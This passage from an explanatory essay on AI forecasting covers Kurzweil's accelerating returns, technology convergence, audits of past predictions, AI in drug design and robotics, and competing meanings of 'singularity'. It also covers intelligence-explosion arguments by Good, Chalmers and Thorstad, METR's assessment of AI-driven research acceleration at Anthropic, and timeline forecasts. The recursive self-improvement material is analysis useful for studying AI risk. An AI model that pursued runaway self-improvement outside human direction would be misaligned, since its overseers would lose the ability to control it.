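and the solution is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, growth becomes faster still. But the exponential comes from the assumptions. Suppose that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so that dW/dt rises only with the square root of W. Knowledge then grows with the square of time. It never stops growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Kurzweil thought his assumption was conservative, because separate improvements in a computer multiply one another's effect. A century of data on computing is on his side there. Passenger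 aircraft are a counterexample, since today's airliners cruise at about the speed of those of the 1960s. One S-curve ended and no faster method took over at a price that travellers would pay.

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law covered all of technology. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, restricted it to information technologies. He gave razors as an example of something outside it, since the step from one blade to two to four doesn't mean that eight are coming. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the first premise much harder to use, because someone now has to show that a field has become an information technology before applying the law to it.

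The Human Genome Project is a good example of the second premise. When it began, critics calculated that sequencing would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. The project finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule because machines and computers improved along the way. Modern chips are arguably the clearest example, since chipmakers depend on nanoscale manufacturing and AI developers depend on the chips.

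However, a fast field helps a slow one only at the steps they share. In Bainbridge and Roco's 2006 volume, contributors predicted that by 2035 it would be affordable to sequence anyone's genome, "so we will fully understand genetic variations in human performance". Sequencing became affordable many years early, but we are still far from that full understanding, because learning what a gene does in a living person is a different job from reading it and involves following people for years. In one forecasting tournament, participants underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology, which fits the same pattern.

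The third premise doesn't follow from the other two, because people can accept convergence and still disagree by decades about how soon AI will match humans. The contributors to the NBIC volumes firmly believed in convergence, yet their median date for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain" was 2085. Kurzweil's date for an AI that can do everything a human can is 2029.

Kurzweil knew that AI would need the right software as well as powerful hardware. He thought the most compelling way to find that software was to scan the brain and copy its design, eventually with robots the size of blood cells travelling through its capillaries by 2030. That would have been full convergence, because both nanotechnology and neuroscience would have contributed to AI. He also mentioned a simpler route, in which computers would learn to read during the 2010s and then work through the world's books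 and journals. Developers built large language models in a way much closer to this second route. Kurzweil deserves credit for foreseeing it, but it hardly supports the convergence argument, because they did it with more computing power and more text, and without a map of the brain.

### All three, or any one?

Talk of several technologies arriving together can make a forecast sound more likely when it ought to sound less likely. Suppose that three technologies each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2035, and that the three are independent. If a prediction needs all of them, its probability is

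0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If any one of them is enough, the prediction fails only when all three do, so its probability is

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 87.5%

The same three estimates therefore make the prediction either a long shot or a near certainty.

Convergence implies that the technologies aren't independent, so the example needs a correction. Suppose there is an even chance that the next decade is a fast one, in which each technology has an 80% chance of being ready, or a slow one, in which each has 20%. Each still has 50% overall. But the chance of all three rises to 26%, and the chance of at least one falls to 74%. Moving together helps a prediction that needs everything and slightly hurts one that has several routes to success. (Advocates of convergence would add that the fields also raise one another's chances, so that 50% is too low to begin with. Maybe so, but that needs evidence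 field by field.)

Drafting a contract or preparing a tax return is closer to the case where any one technology is enough. Neither task needs a robot or biotechnology, and several kinds of AI might each do it, such as a larger general model, an agent that checks its own drafts, or a system trained on one area of law. The chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the sum of their separate chances, though, because all three depend on the same chips and the same investors. A dentist's work is closer to the case where several things must all succeed. To replace the whole of it, a machine would need to diagnose the problem, work precisely in the mouth of a patient who moves, and cost less than the dentist does.

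Many professions mix office work with physical work. An architect draws plans and visits building sites, and a doctor interprets scans and examines patients. Forecasts about the office work depend mostly on AI, but automating the physical work also requires progress in the other technologies. Because these are added requirements, a forecaster who cites them should usually be less confident.

### What the NBIC contributors expected

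The 2002 report described twenty visions and placed them within 10 to 20 years, or by 2022 at the latest. The New Atlantis' *Carried Away with Convergence* compared the report's tone to that of a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000. A few years after the report, Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to date the same visions and published the median dates in the 2006 volume. Nine of the twenty medians fell after 2022, so the people closest to the project were already more cautious than the original overview. Bainbridge added that no one could expect such dates to be accurate. The table compares six of the visions with the situation in December 2026.

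| Vision | Contributors' median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Instant access to needed information anywhere in the world, tailored to the person | 2015 | Largely true for people with a smartphone, more so since chatbots; many people are still offline |
| Wearable sensors for health, pollutants and local hazards | 2015 | Common for heart rate and sleep, rare for pollutants |
| Easy cooperation across languages, distance and specialisms | 2020 | Largely true for distance and the major languages |
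| Robots and software agents "far more useful" | 2025 | True of software agents, less so of robots |
| A human body that is more durable and resists ageing | 2025 | Better treatments for many diseases, but no such general change |
| Fast links between brain and machine that transform factory work and driving | 2030 | Implants for small numbers of patients; no effect on factories or driving |

The visions are loosely worded, and a more lenient or stricter reader could judge several of them differently. Still, the ones about handling information did well and the ones about rebuilding the body did badly. A longer list in the same volume shows the same pattern. The contributors expected that by 2025 people would carry an AI adviser that helps them understand their feelings, and many people now use chatbots that way. But they put widespread 3D printing at 2035, which was too late, so physical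 technologies don't always arrive later than forecast.

Nanotechnology was supposed to unite the four fields. According to *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, the investment bubble burst and the label faded, while the useful parts became materials, tools and manufacturing processes. By contrast, Roco (2023) describes a series of breakthroughs in *National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years*. The two accounts can be reconciled, because nanotechnology improved many products, especially chips, but did not bring the single transformation that the 2002 report described.

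### How Kurzweil's dated predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Few futurists are this clear about what they expect, and Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, has twice checked the accuracy of Kurzweil's lists.

In the first audit, *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on two internet forums. Eighteen came forward, and nine graded statements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each worked in a separate random order so that the early statements would not get all the attention. A second group graded the predictions separately through Youtopia, a site where people collected points for volunteer work. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong used 105 statements and 34 graders.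 Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil, by contrast, judged 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and 12 more "essentially correct", or 86% together. He called 17 partially correct and only 3 wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count of his, in which 102 of 108 were correct or essentially correct.

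Some of the gap comes from how he read his own words. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. In 2010 he counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. These readings are defensible, but most people in 1999 would have pictured something else. Because the book made its predictions by decade, he also gave himself credit for things he thought were only a few years away.

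The volunteers also weren't a neutral panel, since they came mostly from forums for people interested in rationality and the future. Some may not have known that an obscure product existed, and the same predictions scored 42% or 30% depending on who graded them. Nobody asked other people in 1999 to make equally specific predictions, so we have no baseline for judging whether 42% is good. Armstrong thought it was well above chance for claims of this kind, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at assessing himself. That seems fair for his 2009 predictions but generous for his 2019 ones.

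The drop from 42% to 24% is unsurprising, since the horizon doubled from ten years to twenty. On five of the 2019 statements, every grader chose "false", and all five were about virtual reality and touch at a distance, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. The best predictions included one that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption, and one that neural networks would be in wide use, which few people expected in 1999. Kurzweil tended to be right about software and wrong about devices that people would have to wear. His price curves for computing have held up better than his lists of products, and a forecast about lawyers or dentists resembles the product lists more than the price curves.

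### Drug development

Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that medicine had become an information technology. If he was right, convergence should be visible in drug development, because AI can now propose molecules and predict how they will bind to a target in the body.

The most advanced example may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that its developers designed with AI, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. In that trial, reported in June 2026, more than 35% of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on a rival pill. The Japanese company Takeda had bought the drug in 2022 for $4 billion upfront and then ran two large trials with 1,801 patients, as Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports. The US Food and Drug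 Administration (FDA) has since accepted the application for review, and Takeda expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027, more than four years after it bought the already designed molecule. Takeda also followed patients for up to 52 weeks to see whether their skin stayed clear, and faster computing could not have shortened that wait.

IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor of AI services to drug companies, puts the usual time for early research at about 4.5 years. If trials and approval take another 7 years, the total is 11.5. If AI cut early research to one year, the total would fall to 8 years. Even if AI made early research instantaneous, the total would still be 7 years, a saving of less than 40%.

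Speed in design doesn't guarantee a working drug, either. DSP-1181, an early and much-publicised AI-designed drug, ended in 2022 when its developers dropped it. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a count of 117 AI-enabled candidates that had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed the first phase. As of October 2026 the FDA had fully approved none that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). By 9 October the agency had approved 46 new drugs of all kinds that year, as FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists. (The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI, so any claim about the "first AI drug" depends on who is counting.)

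Trials cause most of the delay in drug development, and regulators sometimes act quickly. BioCentury's *Six first-in-class approvals in August* (2026) reports that the FDA approved the cancer drug daraxonrasib in August 2026, 40 days after its maker applied. The arithmetic above leaves out a way AI could help with trials. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so companies would waste fewer trials if AI picked better candidates. That might be worth more than the years saved in design, but too few AI-designed drugs have finished late trials to tell.

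### Robotics

Robotics offers better evidence that gains transfer. Google researchers spent 17 months recording about 130,000 demonstrations of simple tasks with 13 robots, and in 2022 they published a control system trained on them. The next year they took a model already trained on text and images from the web and trained it further on robot data. Its success rate in unfamiliar situations was 62%, compared with 32% for the earlier system. The robots could now use knowledge from the web, such as what a toy dinosaur looks like.

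Those figures are old for this field, and robots have improved since. But the 17 months point to a slow step that developers of language models avoided. They could start from text that people had already written, whereas somebody has to produce most data on gripping, pushing and lifting, either with real machines or in a simulation realistic enough to replace them. Better AI makes each hour of such data more useful, but it doesn't build the hands, motors and batteries or lower their price.

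Mistakes are also harder to correct in the physical world. A robot that succeeds at 99% of its movements will get through 50 in a row only about 61% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. Errors compound in the same way for a programming agent, but it can often run a test, undo the error and try again easily. A robot can retry a failed grip on a box but can't undo a cut in the wrong place, so a surgeon's or dentist's robot would need to be far more reliable on the first attempt than an accountant's software.

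## What "the singularity" means and whether AI is speeding itself up

Robotics and medicine advance slowly because people have to build hardware and wait to see how patients respond to treatment. AI research has fewer such steps. Most of it happens on computers, so an AI that could do this research might quickly produce better AI. Much of the talk of a "singularity" is based on this possibility, but writers use the word for at least four different claims.

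### Four claims with one name

The oldest claim comes from a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, AI improves AI, and each round of improvement makes the next one faster or larger.

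Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that once minds greater than ours exist, our ways of predicting the future will stop working. He saw several routes to such minds, such as AI and the enhancement of human brains, and expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030. The economics newsletter Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his argument that even frightened governments couldn't prevent it, because each advance in automation gives its owner too great an advantage over rivals.

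Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* uses "singularity" to mean the break with earlier history that he expects accelerating technology to cause. Unlike Good's version, his depends on the whole argument about converging fields.

The economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether computing could make economic growth accelerate sharply. His answer depends on how easily computing can replace everything else, such as carpenters and farmland. If cheap computing can replace them, computers take over more and more of the economy and growth speeds up. If it can't, people end up spending most of their money on what computers don't supply, and the economy can grow only about as fast as the supply of those things. Nordhaus tested the idea on economic data and concluded that this singularity was not near.

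| Claim | What has to happen | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | AI designs better AI, and the process feeds itself | Faster economic growth, if AI improves mainly at AI research |
| Vinge, 1993 | Minds beyond ours make the future unforeseeable | Self-improvement, since one superhuman machine might be enough |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Technology as a whole keeps accelerating | A runaway process, since people could still do the research |
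| Nordhaus, 2021 | Economic growth accelerates sharply | Superhuman minds, if cheap and ordinary machines replace enough labour |

Vinge's and Kurzweil's meanings conflict, because if nobody can see past the singularity, as Vinge holds, Kurzweil can't say that people will have merged with machines by then. When an executive or a newspaper announces that the singularity is close, it helps to know which of the four meanings they intend, and in late 2026 they nearly always intend Good's.

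### Exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite

Write x for how capable AI is and dx/dt for how fast x rises. If AI improves in proportion to what it can already do, then

dx/dt = kx

and x grows exponentially, which means that it doubles at regular intervals and never becomes infinite. But suppose that better AI makes each improvement larger and also makes improvements come more often. The rate might then rise with the square of x:

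dx/dt = kx²

Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = 1/(1 − kt), which becomes infinite when t = 1/k. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. With k = 0.1 a year, the two equations give:

| Year | x if dx/dt = kx | x if dx/dt = kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | Infinite |

On the exponential curve, every doubling takes 6.9 years. On the other curve, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into ten years because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10.

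No real process can follow that curve to the end. The twentieth doubling would have to happen in about five minutes, and nobody can train and test a new AI system in that time, let alone build the chips and power stations for it. If each doubling needs at least one training run, and a run takes a month, the process leaves the curve around the seventh doubling, when x is about 64. After that, x doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth but still multiplies it by about 4,000 a year. So the fact that nothing becomes infinite is not very reassuring, and it matters much less than how far the process gets before some limit slows it.

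Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cover all these cases with one number, which they call the total elasticity. It is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology gets 1% better. If it stays at a constant value E, then

dx/dt = kxᴱ

Below 1, growth is slower than exponential, as in the case of discoveries that get harder. At exactly 1 it is exponential. Above 1 the growth rate itself keeps rising, and Cunningham and colleagues speak of a self-sustaining acceleration. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time, a stricter use than Good's.)

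Values of E just above 1 are very hard to recognise from data. With E = 1.1 and the same k and starting point as before, x becomes infinite after 100 years, but its first doubling takes 6.7 years, compared with 6.9 for exponential growth. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two.

### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's idea into a step-by-step argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

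1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

All four lines include the condition "absent defeaters", which covers wars, disasters and a decision not to build such machines. Chalmers also used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his argument doesn't support any date in the 2020s.

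The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether the premises are true. For the first, Chalmers argued that the brain is a physical system that engineers could in principle imitate, and that evolution produced intelligence without any design. For the second, he relied on what he called extendible methods, which can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Programming is usually extendible because programmers can improve a program or train it for longer, whereas human reproduction is not, because repeating it with more effort doesn't produce a cleverer child. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, the same method should soon produce AI above that level.

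For the third premise, which is the most demanding, Chalmers assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the 25th successor is nearly 11 times as capable as the first machine. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never become more than about 21% more capable than the first. Chalmers knew that diminishing returns would defeat the argument, but he thought them unlikely because small differences in ability seem to lead to large differences in results. His example was Turing, who was only somewhat cleverer than other people but helped to invent the computer.

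David Thorstad, also a philosopher, disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that the Turing example shows at most what one step can do, while an explosion needs the gains to continue over many steps. Past research suggests that gains get harder to sustain. The density of transistors on computer chips doubled on schedule for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that a process with several essential parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and that resources run out. He also notes that in some areas, such as computer chess, exponential growth in computing has brought only roughly linear gains in performance. He concludes that people who predict such extraordinary growth need much stronger evidence than they have offered.

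These objections are enough to dispose of Good's "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, say so too: full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion. But the chip industry kept its pace by hiring more people, and people don't become more numerous or more able because chips improve. AI that does research is different, because each improvement also strengthens the research workforce. In the basic version of their model, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

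(effect of past discoveries on new ones) + (effect of better AI on new discoveries) > 1

Thorstad's point about ideas concerns the first term, which studies of many industries put well below 1. If the first term is 0.5 and the second is 0.6, discoveries get harder, as he says, but the total still exceeds 1. *From Grind to Grasp*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems improve, makes the related point that improvements can come faster even while each one takes more work.

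This reply does not refute his point about bottlenecks. The second term shrinks if AI can do only some parts of research, or if researchers run out of computing power for experiments. Whether it is large enough is an empirical question that Chalmers could not have settled in 2010. Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer it in September 2026. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimated the actual effect at 9%, and rising.

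### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. They studied internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

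METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.) METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident about that because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

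Much of the public case that AI is speeding itself up relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The lower figure matters because a company that starts behind can rise quickly by catching up. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration on public measures.

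Outsiders can't check the rest. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that publishing it would show competitors how to speed up. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence, readers have to take METR's word for its main conclusions. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

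Critics quoted by Mother Jones also doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. It has also contradicted Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, judges it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, and says that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Both criticisms imply more acceleration than Anthropic had admitted, so they do little to answer a sceptic who thinks that METR and Anthropic exaggerate together.

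### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can also make faster progress by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. People are still in charge of the work. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, AI speeds up research mostly as an assistant, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own.

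If METR is right, AI must be making individual researchers several times faster, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments, and if the two matter equally, then

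pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing)

With the same computing power, progressing 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff had reported a similar figure in informal polls on the company's Slack, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

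Tadepalli (2026) at first endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he finds such numbers hard to believe. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even 7 times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. By the same calculation, those answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times in labour and only 10–12% in overall progress. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be higher, but not much higher.

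The trade-off question is probably better than the Slack poll, because people can easily remember an afternoon when AI saved them a week of work but find it much harder to average over everything they do. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. But the OpenAI survey covers a different company and uses an older AI model, rather than no AI, as its baseline, so it can't refute a claim about Anthropic.

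Tadepalli also suggests another possible cause. METR ruled out training compute but not computing for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it, and in Cotra's formula, doubling experimental computing would halve the labour speed-up required. Without the hidden data, nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the gain came from AI and how much from hardware. It seems safe to say that AI is speeding up AI research there, but figures of 1.1 and 1.8 are both still defensible, and they lead to very different forecasts.

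### Whether AI can choose the experiments

Besides writing code, AI research involves deciding which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Researchers call this skill "taste". If AI lacked it, people would still limit the pace of research, however fast AI wrote code.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the part of taste that concerns experiments. They wrote eight open-ended research problems in areas such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts. The experts and AI models only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" would be 2.

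Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One likely reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a model that is only slightly better than the expert can pass the expert's final score many hours early. The three-month doubling is a real gain in efficiency, but it doesn't mean that AI is becoming twice as good a researcher every three months.

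None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result may reflect the 40-hour problems more than a difference between people and machines. The test also supplied a quick and reliable score, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop.

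AI does worse at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers in the same areas went on to publish. The AI systems reached about 18% of the human level at matching the ideas in the published papers, and 26% at matching the earlier work those papers cited. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for the researchers' agreement with each other. Both tests measure how closely AI matches human researchers, so an AI with unusual but excellent ideas would score badly. Still, they are a reason not to treat the TasteVal result as a measure of general research ability.

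Taste also changes the calculation about self-sustaining acceleration, which Cunningham and colleagues had done without it. Jaffe and Sherburn added it and found that progress would sustain itself under most of the plausible values if AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, only values in the upper half of that range would be enough, and only while experiments took less than about 30% of the budget.

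### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project responded to METR within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI now makes Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 in the AECI estimate gives about the same number. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

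Their earlier method is easier to follow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) estimated when a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that companies would reach this point at a speed-up of 20. Growing the extra speed from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the true speed-up in August was only 1.2, the date moves to spring 2029, and if the doubling time was 3.5 months, it moves to late 2027.

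The November update uses several methods of this kind, together with the project's full simulation of AI progress, the AI Futures Model:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste at a steady rate | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
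| Continue the rise in research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The close agreement between these dates is less reassuring than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of them use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so if the 1.7 figure is too high, several of the dates are too early.

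Lifland and colleagues admit that the new figure greatly surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They considered several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. Their candor is a reason to trust them more, but the surprise weakens the February 2027 date, which comes from the few runs in which the model happened to match the new figure. If the model was wrong for some reason outside its settings, selecting those runs doesn't fix it. The dates moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

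The model is also sensitive to taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurement of it into Kokotajlo's August version, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

Some critics accept the direction of the update but not its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. Naam goes further, arguing that company data on real research work show AI reaching 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates of that task length are more than 30 times as long. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark counts the time of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist can be up to 10 times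 faster. That still leaves a factor of 3 or more, and somebody has to combine the hundreds of 16-minute pieces that make up a project.

The forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI development on purpose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. If the companies did slow down, the forecast's dates could turn out wrong even if its reasoning about AI was right.

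### What this means for a given profession

For lawyers and accountants, the weakest step in the argument is the one from AI research to other fields. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress mostly accept that AI will get good at AI research, but doubt that this ability will carry over to fields where data are hard to collect. An AI researcher can learn within hours whether a new training method works. An accountant may not learn that a tax return was wrong until an audit three years later, and a lawyer may never learn whether a different clause would have prevented a lawsuit. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks AI will progress in AI research as it has in mathematics, because answers in both are easy to check. If easy checking is why progress in AI research is fast, that is also a reason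 to expect slower progress in professions where answers are hard to check.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI, by contrast, could do the office work of both professions, though not the physical part of a dentist's or surgeon's work. Even so, office jobs would not disappear as soon as such a system passed its laboratory tests.

A profession can also lose much of its work to AI without any singularity. The forecast by Mertens and colleagues for text-based work, for example, extends an existing trend and doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Noahpinion argues more broadly that, at the present steady rate, AI would become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years anyway. So someone with good reasons to reject the singularity still has to look at the ordinary trend in their own field.

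Nordhaus's version could even help some professions. If computing makes most goods cheap but can't replace certain kinds of human work, people will have more money to spend on that work, and those who do it may earn more. Under Vinge's version, professionals have no basis for planning. If the future after superhuman minds is unforeseeable, predicting that lawyers will be out of work in 2040 is no better founded than predicting that they will be rich.

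## Base rates: how often such predictions came true before

Arguments about self-improving AI depend on how AI research works. A forecaster can also leave that question aside and check how often similar predictions came true. This frequency is the base rate, and the set of past predictions used to calculate it is the reference class.

Any forecast belongs to many classes at once, and their success rates can differ widely. Mustafa Suleyman's prediction that AI will automate most office tasks by August 2027 is a dated prediction of human-level AI, a forecast about computing, and a statement by an executive about his own industry. In the best-known collection of dates for human-level AI, every one that had come due by 2012 was wrong, but judges approved of about four in five forecasts about computers and communication from a famous list of 1967. Sceptics and enthusiasts will naturally pick the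 class that supports their view. No calculation can settle the choice, because a narrow class resembles the new case more closely but has few members, while a broad class has many members that may have little to do with AI. The best one can do is try several classes and see which conclusions hold across them.

### What the founders of AI predicted

Histories of AI research usually begin with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the August 1955 funding proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if ten people worked together for a summer. The problems included using language and forming concepts. That was far too hopeful, but the proposal set no date for human-level AI, so it's a weaker example of a failed forecast than people often suggest. In *The errors, insights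 and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call the forecast wildly inaccurate but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time.

Forecasters soon gave firmer dates. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of these to their original sources, including several by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and I. J. Good, who had introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion.

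| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
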